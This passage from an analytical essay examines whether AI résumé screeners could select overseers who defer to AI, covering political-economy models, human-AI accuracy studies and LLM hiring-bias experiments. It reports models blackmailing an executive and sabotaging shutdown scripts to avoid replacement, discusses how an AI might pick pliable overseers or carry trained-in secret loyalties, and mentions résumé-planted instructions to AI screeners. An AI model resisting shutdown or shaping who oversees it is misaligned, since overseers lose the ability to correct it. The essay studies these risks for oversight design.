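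This is reasonable but indirect evidence for loyalty. Two people who worked in the same ministry may never have met, and connections based on birthplace or education showed no significant relationship with promotion. The two studies also measured different outcomes, rank within the Central Committee in one and promotion out of a province in the other.

Egorov and Sonin cite the later study as confirmation that the trade-off exists. In one sense it is, because talent seems to have helped officials most when leaders had some reason to trust them. But the study also shows that a ruler may be able to promote capable people if he has another source of loyalty, such as an old working relationship. An AI that wanted protection might likewise choose highly skilled overseers who had built their careers on its success, and their qualifications would make the choice look sound.

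### What does an AI have to lose?

An AI could select overseers as these rulers select advisers only if it had a stake in keeping its position, could tell which candidates threatened it, and had enough influence over the appointment to act on that knowledge.

The stake is the most doubtful of these. An AI has no pension to protect and no fear of execution. In the worked example, a ruler with nothing to lose from an overthrow would always choose the sharp adviser, because the mediocre one would only lead him to mount extra defences. An AI indifferent to correction or shutdown would have no reason of this kind to prefer a weak overseer.

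An old reply to this argument is that an AI given almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if nobody turns it off, so it could resist replacement without valuing its own existence. Tests of language models provide some support. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several developers in a fictional company, where they read in the company's email that an executive planned to replace them. Many of them tried to blackmail the executive. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found the same year that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems.

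Researchers dispute what these results mean. The blackmail scenario left the models few other ways to keep their position. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models in the shutdown test had merely found their instructions ambiguous, and the sabotage disappeared when the researchers stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade still found some sabotage in other tests despite explicit instructions. Developers have since reported that further training can make such behaviour rare in similar tests. The evidence shows that models can act against their own replacement in some settings, but not that they have a lasting aim to avoid it.

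Choosing overseers would also require more foresight than blackmail. In Anthropic's scenario, a named person planned to shut the AI down that afternoon, whereas a new overseer might not challenge the AI for years. Developers often replace a model within a year, so the version that screened the candidates might be gone before any of them rejected a recommendation. In Zakharov's model, the rulers who care most about the future are the ones who hire incompetent subordinates. An AI would have to care about what happened to its successors, or about some goal that outlasted it, to have a similar reason for choosing pliable overseers.

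If the screening AI and the system under oversight are copies of the same model, they can share a blind spot whether or not they count as one AI. But a copy that screens personnel only has a motive to protect a copy that runs the power grid if it treats that copy's position as its own, or if both pursue the same goal.

### Finding the overseers who would object

An AI with a stake in the selection would still have to work out which candidates threatened it. Like a security agency, it would have little evidence to learn from, because overseers rarely have occasion to shut a system down and rejected candidates never get the chance. A candidate's published opinions might help, but someone who criticises AI in newspapers could still be a worse inspector than someone who quietly favours it.

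The ruler in Egorov and Sonin's model does not know how large a reward the challenger would give his adviser, so he can't identify traitors directly. Instead, he chooses an adviser who can't judge when treachery would succeed. Similarly, an AI would not have to predict who would object to its mistakes if it could favour people who lacked the skill to see them. Qualifications are much easier to assess than character, so the requirement is less demanding than it first appears. However, an employer can also read qualifications, and might ask why the software had passed over every applicant who could interpret an oil test.

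An AI that draws up the shortlist can influence an appointment far more than one that only matches records. Suppose that 100 of 500 applicants would reliably reject the AI's bad recommendations. A shortlist of five drawn at random would contain one of them on average, but about a third of such lists would contain none, so a committee could not conclude from one such list that something was wrong. The probability of this happening by chance for ten vacancies in a row would be about 1 in 70,000, but the committee would notice the pattern only if it knew which of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

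A more capable AI might have less reason to choose weak overseers. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a model in which the danger to a ruler comes from his own deputy, who may try to take over. In this model, incompetent rulers tend to have no regular deputy, most others choose someone of middling ability, and the most competent can risk appointing very able deputies, as Kemal Atatürk did with İsmet İnönü in Turkey. The comparison with AI is loose, because an overseer who removes an AI does not take its place. But an AI that seldom made mistakes would have less to fear from a competent overseer, unless it wanted something that the overseer had a duty to prevent.

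### People who want loyal overseers

These doubts about motive don't apply to the people who control a screening AI. A minister or company director may have a lot to lose, and can tell the software what to look for. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of many others, who could refuse. AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. The paper also warns about "secret loyalties", which someone could build into an AI system so that it serves them while appearing to serve everyone.

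Their main concern is AI that replaces disobedient people. Until AI can replace all of them, a leader might use it to choose who remains. He could openly instruct it to favour candidates who are "committed to the leadership's priorities", or have someone train that preference into the model, where a person reading the instructions would not find it.

Software could also remove a limit that earlier rulers faced. According to Harris, Stalin's Secretariat was so overworked that it assigned most officials without knowing much about them. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a post, one in ten has the necessary skill, one in ten is loyal to the leader, and the two traits are unrelated. About 20 applicants have both. A personnel office with time to read only 50 files would find, on average, one such person in every two searches, and would usually have to choose between skill and loyalty. Software that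 read all 2,000 files could offer the leader several people with both.

That assumes the files reveal loyalty, which is far from certain. Dorothy Bailey's case showed how easily officials can mistake an ordinary opinion for disloyalty, and software that learned from such officials would repeat the error more often. But a leader with 2,000 applicants may not care, because even if the software wrongly rejected half of the loyal people, he could still choose from about 10 who were both loyal and skilled.

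An overseer chosen this way need not be pliable towards the AI. She might have an excellent catch rate, rejecting every faulty recommendation about transformers and power lines, but still approve a plan to cut off electricity to a district that had voted against the governor who appointed her.

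## How a search for trustworthy people can select deferential ones

Suppose an AI has no stake in who oversees it, and the organisation that uses it sincerely wants overseers who will catch its mistakes. The AI could still choose people who defer to it. The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can directly observe how well a candidate would oversee an AI.
2. A screening AI therefore relies on proxies.
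3. At least one proxy that counts heavily in the score goes together with deference to the AI, even among equally able candidates.
4. The screener accepts only a small share of the applicants.
5. So the people it chooses defer to the AI more, on average, than the applicants as a whole.

This argument does not assume that the AI intends to select deferential people. Similarly, a basketball coach who picks tall players ends up with a team that has large feet, even if the coach never considers shoe size.

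The conclusion holds only on average, and it concerns deference, which can be warranted, rather than pliability. It leaves open the harder question of whether the chosen people oversee the AI worse than others would have.

### What an employer can observe

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This reduction is hard to measure even for people who already do the job, because the harms they prevent never appear in accident figures. Candidates have not overseen anything yet, and the employer never learns how those it rejected would have performed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) stresses that overseers also need sustained motivation, and an interview can't show whether someone will still be checking material carefully in three years.

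An employer can get closer by watching candidates work with an AI. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) design tests of this kind in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. The main difficulty is that the AI can often do the whole task, so a candidate who pastes in the question and submits the AI's answer passes along with the skilled ones. If this works on half of the questions, the test needs about three times as many questions to measure people as precisely. The researchers simulated copying and other shortcuts on 16 questions. Ten held up against plain copying, but only three of those held up against every shortcut they tried. When they later applied stricter grading rules, only one of 155 copied answers passed. These results come from simulations rather than real candidates, and the researchers work for an institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

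The first premise is therefore true only to a degree, since an employer who pays for a good test can observe part of a candidate's ability. The second premise still holds, because even a good test result is only a proxy for performance over years of work. Many employers will presumably use references and personality questionnaires instead, since these proxies are cheaper.

### Marking candidates for agreement

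The third premise needs the most support, and it could come true in several ways. The most direct is that an employer gives candidates some past cases and counts how often they reach the same decision as the AI. The AI's decisions are already on file, whereas an expert might need a day to work out the right answer to a single case.

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models the same temptation in human bosses, and *Why Yes Men*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, explains the model step by step. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best thickness for a pipe wall. A worker can measure it, and more effort gives a more accurate measurement. The boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the worker's effort only by how close the two figures are. Paying for closeness encourages effort, because a careless measurement will usually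 be further from the boss's estimate. But it also gives the worker a reason to find out what the boss thinks. A worker who measures 10 millimetres, and then hears that the boss favours 14, earns more by reporting something in between, so the report partly reflects the boss's own opinion.

The worker in this model conforms because the firm needs a way to reward effort, not because anyone enjoys flattery. Prendergast showed that some firms would do better to give up performance pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports. If they are right, badly designed rewards produce yes-men, and an employer who rewards people for agreeing with an AI could choose a better rule.

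Hanson noticed that the model does not fit real bosses very well. A boss who wants honest effort should hide their own estimate until the worker has reported, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. An AI that issues recommendations resembles these bosses, because the overseer sees its opinion at the start of every case and can easily conform. An employer could hide the AI's answers in an entrance test, but candidates would then have to guess them, which would be easier for someone who had used the same AI model for years.

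In Prendergast's model, rewards change what one worker reports, whereas a screener chooses among people who already differ. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an AI has made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and got 950 right. One candidate judges each case independently and is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the AI is. She and the AI are both right in 855 cases and both wrong in 5, so they agree in 86 per cent. Another candidate copies the AI and agrees with it in 100 per cent. If the employer scores candidates on agreement with the AI, the copier wins, although he would catch none of the AI's 50 errors and the independent candidate would catch 45.

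This assumes that her mistakes are independent of the AI's, which matters a great deal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that the overlap between what a person knows and what an AI knows helps determine whether the person, the AI or both together should decide. Suppose a third candidate is also right in 900 cases, but finds the same cases difficult as the AI does and spots only 25 of its 50 errors. He disagrees with 75 of its correct decisions, so he agrees with it in 90 per cent of cases. He is as accurate as the independent candidate and has never looked at the AI's answers, but the agreement score ranks him above her because he tends to make the same mistakes as the AI.

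### Marking candidates for accuracy

A careful employer would mark the candidates against the right answers, but in this example the copier would still score higher, at 95 per cent to the independent candidate's 90. The independent candidate catches the AI's errors in 4.5 per cent of all cases but wrongly overrides it in 9.5 per cent. She is the better choice only if a missed error does more than 2.1 times as much harm as a wrong override (9.5 divided by 4.5).

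Peh and colleagues give a general form of the rule that Osei needed when she saw the odd moisture reading. Leaving out any separate rewards for correct decisions, an overseer should reject a recommendation only if her evidence has at least this strength:

strength needed = (chance the AI is right / chance it is wrong) × (cost of a false override / cost of a missed error)

If missing an AI error and wrongly overriding the AI are equally harmful, the independent candidate should override only if she is at least 19 times as likely to disagree when the AI is wrong as when it is right. She is only nine times as likely, so she should defer. If a missed error is three times as harmful as a wrong override, the threshold falls to a little over 6, and she should override.

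Scoring can also unintentionally reward candidates for copying the AI. Peh and colleagues record how long candidates take but don't score it, because someone who forwards the AI's work unread will always finish first.

### The case for deferring to a better judge

These figures support a serious objection to the whole argument, which is that the apparent bias towards deference may just be good judgment about who is usually right. In the example, the independent candidate and the AI disagree in 140 cases, and the AI is right in 95 of them. If the stakes are ordinary, she should defer, and a screener that prefers people who defer has found the better candidates.

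Experiments support the objection. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the AI's help 69 per cent.

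The result was reversed when people were better than the AI. In a bird identification task, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time and people 81 per cent, but together they were right 90 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so more tasks will now resemble the hotel review task.

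Lie detection is another example. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the verdicts of a model with 90 per cent accuracy were right only 76 per cent of the time. They would have been right about 89 per cent of the time if they had always followed it.

Some people who worry about AI also expect to defer to it. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that avoiding deference will become less competitive as AI improves. It suggests that handing almost all of the work of managing AI risks to AI systems may be the best available strategy if there is very little time. On this view, an overseer who insists on their own judgment could make the world more dangerous.

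### What a copier adds

The objection is strong, but if deference is always best, there is no reason to have an overseer for these decisions. In the example, the AI's decisions are right 95 per cent of the time with or without the copier, so the organisation could leave the post empty and save his salary. An organisation that does want an overseer needs somebody who will sometimes disagree.

The best overseer in the example would be a fourth candidate, more like Osei, who judges the cases as well as the independent candidate does but objects only when her evidence is strong. She drops 90 of the independent candidate's 95 mistaken objections and 15 of the 45 correct ones, so she catches 30 errors and rejects 5 good recommendations. She is right in 97.5 per cent of cases, more often than the AI.

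| Candidate | Agrees with the AI | Is right | Errors caught (of 50) | Correct decisions rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 100% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Judges independently | 86% | 90% | 45 | 95 |
| Shares its blind spots | 90% | 90% | 25 | 75 |
| Objects selectively | 96.5% | 97.5% | 30 | 5 |

Marking for accuracy would find the selective candidate, but marking for agreement would still put the copier first.

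A person can add something to a better judge by deciding the right cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI to check 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual people 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of the people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving those sentences to the people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent when the people could see evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict. When they also saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

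In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which the model had got wrong. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but did not significantly raise it on the others. When the model was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time. So people do not reliably defer only when they should.

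One way to avoid this is to have the person judge first. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately and a tiebreaker settles any disagreement. It did better than giving people the AI's advice, even with explanations, except where the people were no more accurate than chance. But the arrangement depends on people having their own opinions. If the person has learned to predict the AI's decision, the two will rarely disagree and the tiebreaker will rarely be used.

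Past accuracy also doesn't guarantee that an AI will stay accurate. If a faulty update cut its accuracy from 95 to 80 per cent, the copier's accuracy would fall to 80 too, while the independent candidate's would remain at 90. Redwood Research attaches similar conditions to its proposal. The AI must not be scheming against the people who rely on it, and it should remain open to human correction. Someone has to notice if those conditions fail.

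The objection therefore shows that a more independent overseer is not always a better one. An employer who scores candidates on their accuracy in realistic cases, and weights each of the two kinds of mistake by the harm it does, has a good answer to the third premise. Many employers will not have enough cases with known answers to do this and will have to judge candidates in other ways.

### Good manners and quiet records

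A screener might value cooperativeness, as most employers would. The closest personality trait is agreeableness. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports that psychologists originally treated compliance as part of this trait, and that earlier research suggests agreeable people are more likely to comply with other people. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* describes a study that linked agreeableness to trust in other people, and trust in other people to trust in automated driving. These findings make a link between agreeableness and deference plausible, but none of them concerns professional overseers, so they don't show how strong the link would be in that job.

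Other valued traits, such as experience, probably make people less deferential to AI. *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* reviews a study in which people with experience of an industry relied less on an AI assistant when it was wrong, and another in which experienced drivers of farm vehicles were more reluctant than novices to rely on automated collision alarms. Self-confidence seems to help a little too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on the examination of tissue samples, people who were more confident in their unaided judgment relied slightly less on the AI's advice, though the effect was barely significant. But people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. An interviewer who favors candidates for saying they are confident working with AI could therefore easily select the more deferential ones.

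The third premise is too weak because one proxy can cancel another. Suppose a score gives equal weight to cooperativeness and expertise, which are uncorrelated, and that their correlations with deference are 0.3 and minus 0.3 respectively. The total score then has no correlation with deference. If the screener gives cooperativeness twice the weight, the correlation becomes about 0.13. The argument works only if the total score favours deference, and nobody can tell whether it does from a single proxy.

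*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* also lists conscientiousness, the trait that includes rule-following, as a likely influence on compliance. A screener that selects conscientious people could raise or lower deference, depending on the workplace's rules. A conscientious overseer whose manual tells her to check the serial number on every lab report will do so, and will catch errors that a relaxed colleague would miss. But if her manual tells her to accept the system's recommendation unless she can document a reason not to, the same trait may make her accept more recommendations.

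A record free of disputes is a more worrying proxy than personality. In the worked example, the independent overseer would raise 140 objections in 1,000 cases, about two-thirds of them mistaken, while the copier would raise none. Unless somebody later counts the errors the independent overseer caught and the ones the copier let through, the independent overseer will look like a troublemaker with poor judgment at her annual review.

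A model trained on ten years of promotions could learn to prefer deferential people even if no one had written that preference down. The managers who made those promotions may have favored deferential employees only to avoid paperwork, without thinking about AI.

Language models' own preferences may also affect vetting. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that several models tended to favour other versions of a résumé over one that stressed verification and human oversight.

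### Candidates who adapt and candidates who stay away

Applicants try to work out what a screener likes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) mentions that some put instructions to AI screeners in their résumés. A more ordinary applicant might read that a screening AI prefers people who are enthusiastic about AI, and change a paragraph about "checking automated results" into one about "making the most of automated tools".

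This would not necessarily lead to more deferential overseers. If every applicant praises AI, the praise no longer separates those who mean it from those who don't, and it becomes a weaker sign of deference. A sceptic who writes an enthusiastic letter may still reject bad recommendations once she has the job. But the screener then favours people who are willing to write what it rates highly over those too frank to do so. Captain Tilley lost his career in the missile force because he answered a question honestly, and an applicant who knows of such cases will be more careful.

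Others may never apply. Someone who distrusts AI may not want an AI to judge her, or may assume that it will reject her. She may also take the job and leave after a year because nobody acts on her objections. This is conjecture, but these effects would not need to be large to matter. Suppose deference follows a bell curve in the population. About 16 in 100 people would be at least one standard deviation less deferential than average. Call them sceptics. If half of them stay away, only about 9 in 100 applicants will be sceptics, however fairly the screener treats those who apply.

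### How strict selection magnifies a weak preference

The fourth premise matters because even a weak preference can have a visible effect when a screener chooses a few people from a large pool. In another example with invented numbers, an AI's scores and candidates' deference both follow bell curves. The correlation between them is a weak 0.2, so differences in deference account for only 4 per cent of the variation in scores.

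If the AI accepts the top 10 per cent, their average score is 1.755 standard deviations above the pool's. Multiplying this by 0.2, the correlation between score and deference, shows that their average deference is about 0.35 standard deviations above the pool's. Most people would not notice a difference of that size between two individuals.

Sceptics make up 16 per cent of the pool, so a panel of twelve people drawn from it at random has about a one in eight chance of containing none. Among the people the AI accepts, the share of sceptics falls to between 8 and 9 per cent, and the chance of a panel without one rises to about one in three.

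| Share of applicants accepted | Rise in average deference (standard deviations) | Chance that a panel of twelve has no sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 13% |
| Top half | 0.16 | 22% |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 35% |
| Top 1% | 0.53 | 48% |

If a twelve-member panel loses its only sceptic, it loses a vote, and the other eleven members may never discuss the objections that person would have raised.

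The table also shows where the fourth premise fails. A screener that rejects only the worst 5 per cent of applicants would raise average deference by 0.02 standard deviations, so a security check that most people pass has little effect on deference. A hiring tool that cuts 500 applicants to a shortlist of five corresponds to the table's bottom row. If the same AI also screened the next round of applicants, with help from the overseers it had already chosen, the effect might grow.

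Strict selection also magnifies the score's benefits. If the score in this example also had a correlation of 0.4 with the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, the top 10 per cent would average 0.7 standard deviations above the pool in that ability. They would be twice as far above average in ability as in deference, and might well catch more errors than a random group. The premises imply only that the employer could have selected equally able people who deferred less.

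Workplace pressures can also limit what selection achieves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists but seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* found signs that people rely on AI more under time pressure. Selecting sceptics will not help much if every overseer has forty seconds for each case.

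### Human managers have favourites too

A defender of screening AI can reply that human selectors have the same fault. The bosses in Prendergast's model are people, and the economists Rusinowska and Vergopoulos have modelled workers who try to please managers by adopting their opinions, and managers who favour certain employees. Removing the AI from hiring would return the decision to people who like agreement at least as much.

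Human managers can also produce deferential overseers, because a manager who likes agreement chooses people who agree with the manager. But managers differ in what they think of AI. If twelve managers each fill one post, and six prefer enthusiasts while six prefer sceptics, the people they appoint will hold a mixture of views. One model that screens for all twelve posts would tilt every appointment in the same direction.

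An overseer who defers to her manager, like one chosen for loyalty to a governor, can still reject the AI's faulty recommendations if the manager doesn't mind. A manager whose bonus depends on the AI's success will mind, and a human selector may then favour deference to the AI more strongly than the vetting software would. Finding out which selector is worse in a particular organisation would require giving both the same candidates and comparing their choices.

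## Experiments on language models that screen candidates

Applicants who distrust AI may also differ from enthusiastic ones in education, experience and much else, so a screener's choices between real people are hard to interpret. Researchers avoid this problem with matched-pair tests, in which they show a screener two files that differ in only one trait. Mao and colleagues used such tests to find out whether job applicants' opinions of AI affect language models' choices between them.

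### One résumé, four attitudes

The researchers started with 2,484 real résumés from 24 occupations and kept the 566 that had a suitable self-introduction and did not mention AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each introduction in four ways. Each rewrite had to preserve the facts about the candidate, change as little as possible and stay within 20 per cent of the original length.

In the AI-trusting version, the candidate expresses confidence in AI and recommends more automation. In the sceptical version, the candidate knows AI well but wants people to verify its output and keep the power to decide. The neutral candidate uses AI for tasks such as drafting and analysis, and routinely reviews the results. The fourth version does not mention AI and covers communication and reliability instead.

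Seven models from four developers compared these versions two at a time and picked the stronger applicant for the job. Models often favour whichever text comes first, so each model saw every pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. They then calculated

score = 100 × (wins − losses) / number of comparisons

Ties count as zero. With no ties, a score of 80 means the first version won 90 of every 100 comparisons and lost 10. A negative score means the second version did better.

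| Model | Trusting against neutral | Trusting against sceptical | No mention of AI against sceptical | Trusting against sceptical, different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.2 | 50.7 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 80.7 | 12.9 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.7 | 54.6 | 54.2 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34.5 | 55.7 | 58.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.8 | 42.0 | 6.2 | 19.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 | 0.5 |
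| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.9 | 52.7 | 21.2 | 3.6 |

All seven models preferred every other version of the candidate to the sceptic. They preferred even the candidate who never mentioned AI, though three of them only slightly. Unfamiliarity with AI can't be the reason, because the candidate knows AI in the sceptical version, and every model preferred both the trusting and the neutral candidate to the one who didn't mention it.

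Open trust in AI mattered less. GPT-4o clearly preferred the trusting candidate to the neutral one, but several models hardly distinguished between them, and Gemini 3 Flash strongly preferred the neutral one. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both preferred the neutral candidate to all the others. That candidate, who uses AI and routinely reviews its work, sounds much like Osei, the best of the four candidates for the power-grid job.

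The models often explained their choices by calling the less sceptical candidate more "efficient" or "strategic". Such explanations are weak evidence of what drove the choice. *Can AI Judge You?*, which tested four models on 210 résumés, found that their decisions often did not match their stated reasons.

GPT-4o showed much the same preferences for jobs such as chef, where an opinion about AI reveals little about ability. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that in other jobs a positive attitude may be evidence that someone adapts well to new tools. The description that GPT-4o used for the sceptic also goes beyond caution by calling human oversight "non-negotiable", and an accountancy firm might reasonably wonder whether such a person would use its software.

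### When the candidates are different people

The models could get these high scores even if they gave attitude very little weight. Both versions describe the same person with the same qualifications, and the model has to choose one. A model with a slight but consistent bias against sceptical language could therefore reject the sceptic every time, which would give a score of 100.

In an appendix, Mao and colleagues describe a more realistic test. They took two different people from the same line of work, made one trusting and the other sceptical, and then swapped the attitudes. If the same person won both times, the pair counted as a tie, because something other than attitude had decided the result. On this test, shown in the last column of the table, GPT-4o's score fell from 80.7 to 5.7, so on balance attitude decided the outcome in about 6 of every 100 pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score fell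 below 1, though the model still favoured the neutral candidate over the sceptic by 5 points.

An effect on 6 pairs in 100 can still matter when few applicants get through. A rough calculation assumes that GPT-4o's ratings of applicants follow a bell curve and that sceptical language lowers the rating of everyone who uses it by the same amount. To change the outcome in about 6 of 100 random pairs, the reduction would have to be about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the cut-off lets through 10 per cent of trusting applicants, about 8.3 per cent of equally qualified sceptics will pass. If it lets through only 1 per cent of trusting applicants, about 0.76 per cent of sceptics will pass, which is a quarter fewer. With that stricter cut-off, a pool that began with equal numbers of each would produce a group that was about 43 per cent sceptical, so the bias would be real but many of those selected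 would still be sceptics.

The true effect could be smaller or larger. The models read only the self-introductions, and a full résumé would have given them more facts to weigh against a sentence about AI. The form of the question may matter too. In *Can AI Judge You?*, numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail verdicts did, and choices between two candidates changed with the order in which the model saw them. Mao and colleagues avoided numerical scores because models tend to rate nearly every real résumé highly. If an employer uses numerical scores, sceptics might lose a fraction of a point or nothing.

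### Boards that share one attitude

The second half of the study simulates company boards whose five directors all share one of the four attitudes to AI. GPT-4o wrote and checked 77 business proposals, then analysed each one in the role of strategic adviser. It also played the directors, who decided by majority vote. Each board considered every proposal twice, once with an AI named as its author and once with a human, for a total of 154 decisions per board.

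Judging by the published percentages, 40 of the proposals were sound and 37 were flawed. Each flawed proposal sounded persuasive but contained one fatal error that a careful reader could find in the text. For example, a proposal might project savings larger than the department's budget, or let an AI agent spend without limit. About half of all the proposals would have handed executive decisions to AI agents, and the rest concerned ordinary business.

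| Directors' attitude | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to delegate to AI | Other flawed proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| No mention of AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

If we treat the proposals like an AI's recommendations, the sceptical boards had a catch rate of about 85 per cent and the trusting boards about 14 per cent. The sceptical boards approved as many sound proposals as the trusting boards did, so they did not achieve this by rejecting everything, as Brandt would. They did show some prejudice, rejecting 2 of the 20 sound proposals to delegate work to AI when the label named an AI as the author and none when it named a human.

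These striking differences come partly from the researchers' instructions. They told the trusting directors that human judgment is often slow or biased and that AI is objective, then gave them each proposal with an analysis labelled as the work of an autonomous AI agent. They told the sceptical directors that AI often hallucinates when nobody supervises it closely. A model that follows its instructions will look harder for errors in the second case. GPT-4o found most of the errors when told to be suspicious, so it was evidently able to find them. The experiment shows that an instruction to trust AI can make this model less careful. Only a test on people could show whether a human director who likes AI would overlook an impossible budget.

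The neutral boards approved more than three-quarters of the flawed proposals. This result is harder to attribute to their instructions, which called for routine reviews and did not tell them to trust AI. Two of the screening models had preferred neutral candidates to every other kind. If human directors behaved the same way, an employer could end up with weak scrutiny without hiring any AI enthusiasts.

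Majority voting probably amplifies differences between individual directors. If each of five directors independently approved 65 per cent of flawed proposals, their board would approve 76 per cent. If each approved 30 per cent, the board would approve 16 per cent.

The two halves of the study are also not directly linked, because the researchers gave all five directors the same attitude instead of using the screening models to choose them. The test with different people suggests that screening would shift the mixture of attitudes only slightly, so a real board would usually include someone who disagreed and who might point out the impossible budget before the vote.

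### Telling the model to ignore attitudes

Mao and colleagues tried several changes to the screening instructions. In the simplest, they told the model to disregard enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless the job required a specific technical skill. In another, they asked it to act as a human personnel expert. They also designed Merit-Attitude Factorization, in which the model scores each candidate from 0 to 10 for skills, impact and professionalism, records their attitude to AI in a separate fourth field, and averages only the first three scores.

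| Instructions to GPT-4o | Trusting against no mention of AI | Trusting against sceptical | No mention of AI against sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1 | 80.7 | 12.9 |
| Ignore attitudes to AI | 4.4 | 58.8 | 81.6 |
| Act as a human expert | 80.2 | 78.6 | 7.6 |
| Score attitude separately | 13.6 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Asking the model to act as a human expert changed little. The other two methods removed most of the trusting candidate's advantage over the one who didn't mention AI, and reduced the sceptic's disadvantage against the trusting candidate. But they made the sceptic do far worse against the candidate who didn't mention AI. Gemini 3 Flash responded similarly. When it scored attitude separately, the trusting candidate's lead over the one who didn't mention AI fell from 51 to 16, while the sceptic's deficit against the one who didn't mention AI grew from 58 to 80.

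Mao and colleagues suggest this happens because a sentence about checking AI output expresses an attitude but may also be evidence of a useful skill. If the model ignores the whole sentence as opinion, the sceptic gets no credit for the skill, while a rival who used the same space to describe good communication still gets credit for communicating well. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately.

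If it is right, an instruction to ignore attitudes would be particularly unsuitable for choosing overseers. Experience finding an AI's errors is among the best qualifications a candidate could offer, and the screener might disregard it along with her opinions.

### Models that favour AI as a subject

A model might also overrate AI itself, regardless of how it rates people who trust AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They asked for the top five options in investment, study, careers and new businesses, and AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place. Nobody knows how often it should appear, so this alone does not prove a bias.

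Their salary test has a better benchmark. The researchers used American government records to pair AI jobs with similar jobs outside AI, then swapped the titles while keeping the occupation, location, industry and other details the same. An AI title raised the models' salary estimates by about 10 per cent, although the recorded wages in these pairs differed by less than 3 per cent. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes award, by about 28 per cent relative to similar computing programmes.

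A screener with this bias might overrate an applicant whose last job title included "AI", whether she sold AI systems or found faults in them. The bias would therefore not necessarily favour deferential people.

*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether AI-assisted hiring identifies top candidates better than human-only hiring, and whether the reverse is true. All ten leaned towards AI-assisted hiring. Some rejected the claim favouring human-only hiring more firmly than they endorsed the one favouring AI. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, was almost neutral on whether AI-assisted hiring is better.

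By contrast, all eight models tested in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms. Trabelsi and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that models may still favour algorithms when making choices. A model's stated opinion of AI is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat applicants.

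### Models that favour a style of writing

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, and the screening model may favor the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. They had several models rewrite the opening summaries, then asked each model to choose between its own version and the human one.

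After the researchers adjusted for measurable signs of quality, such as length and clarity of structure, the larger models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human-written one about 9 per cent. The researchers also simulated hiring rounds in which four of ten applicants were shortlisted for interview. Applicants who wrote their summaries with the employer's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely, depending on the occupation, to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

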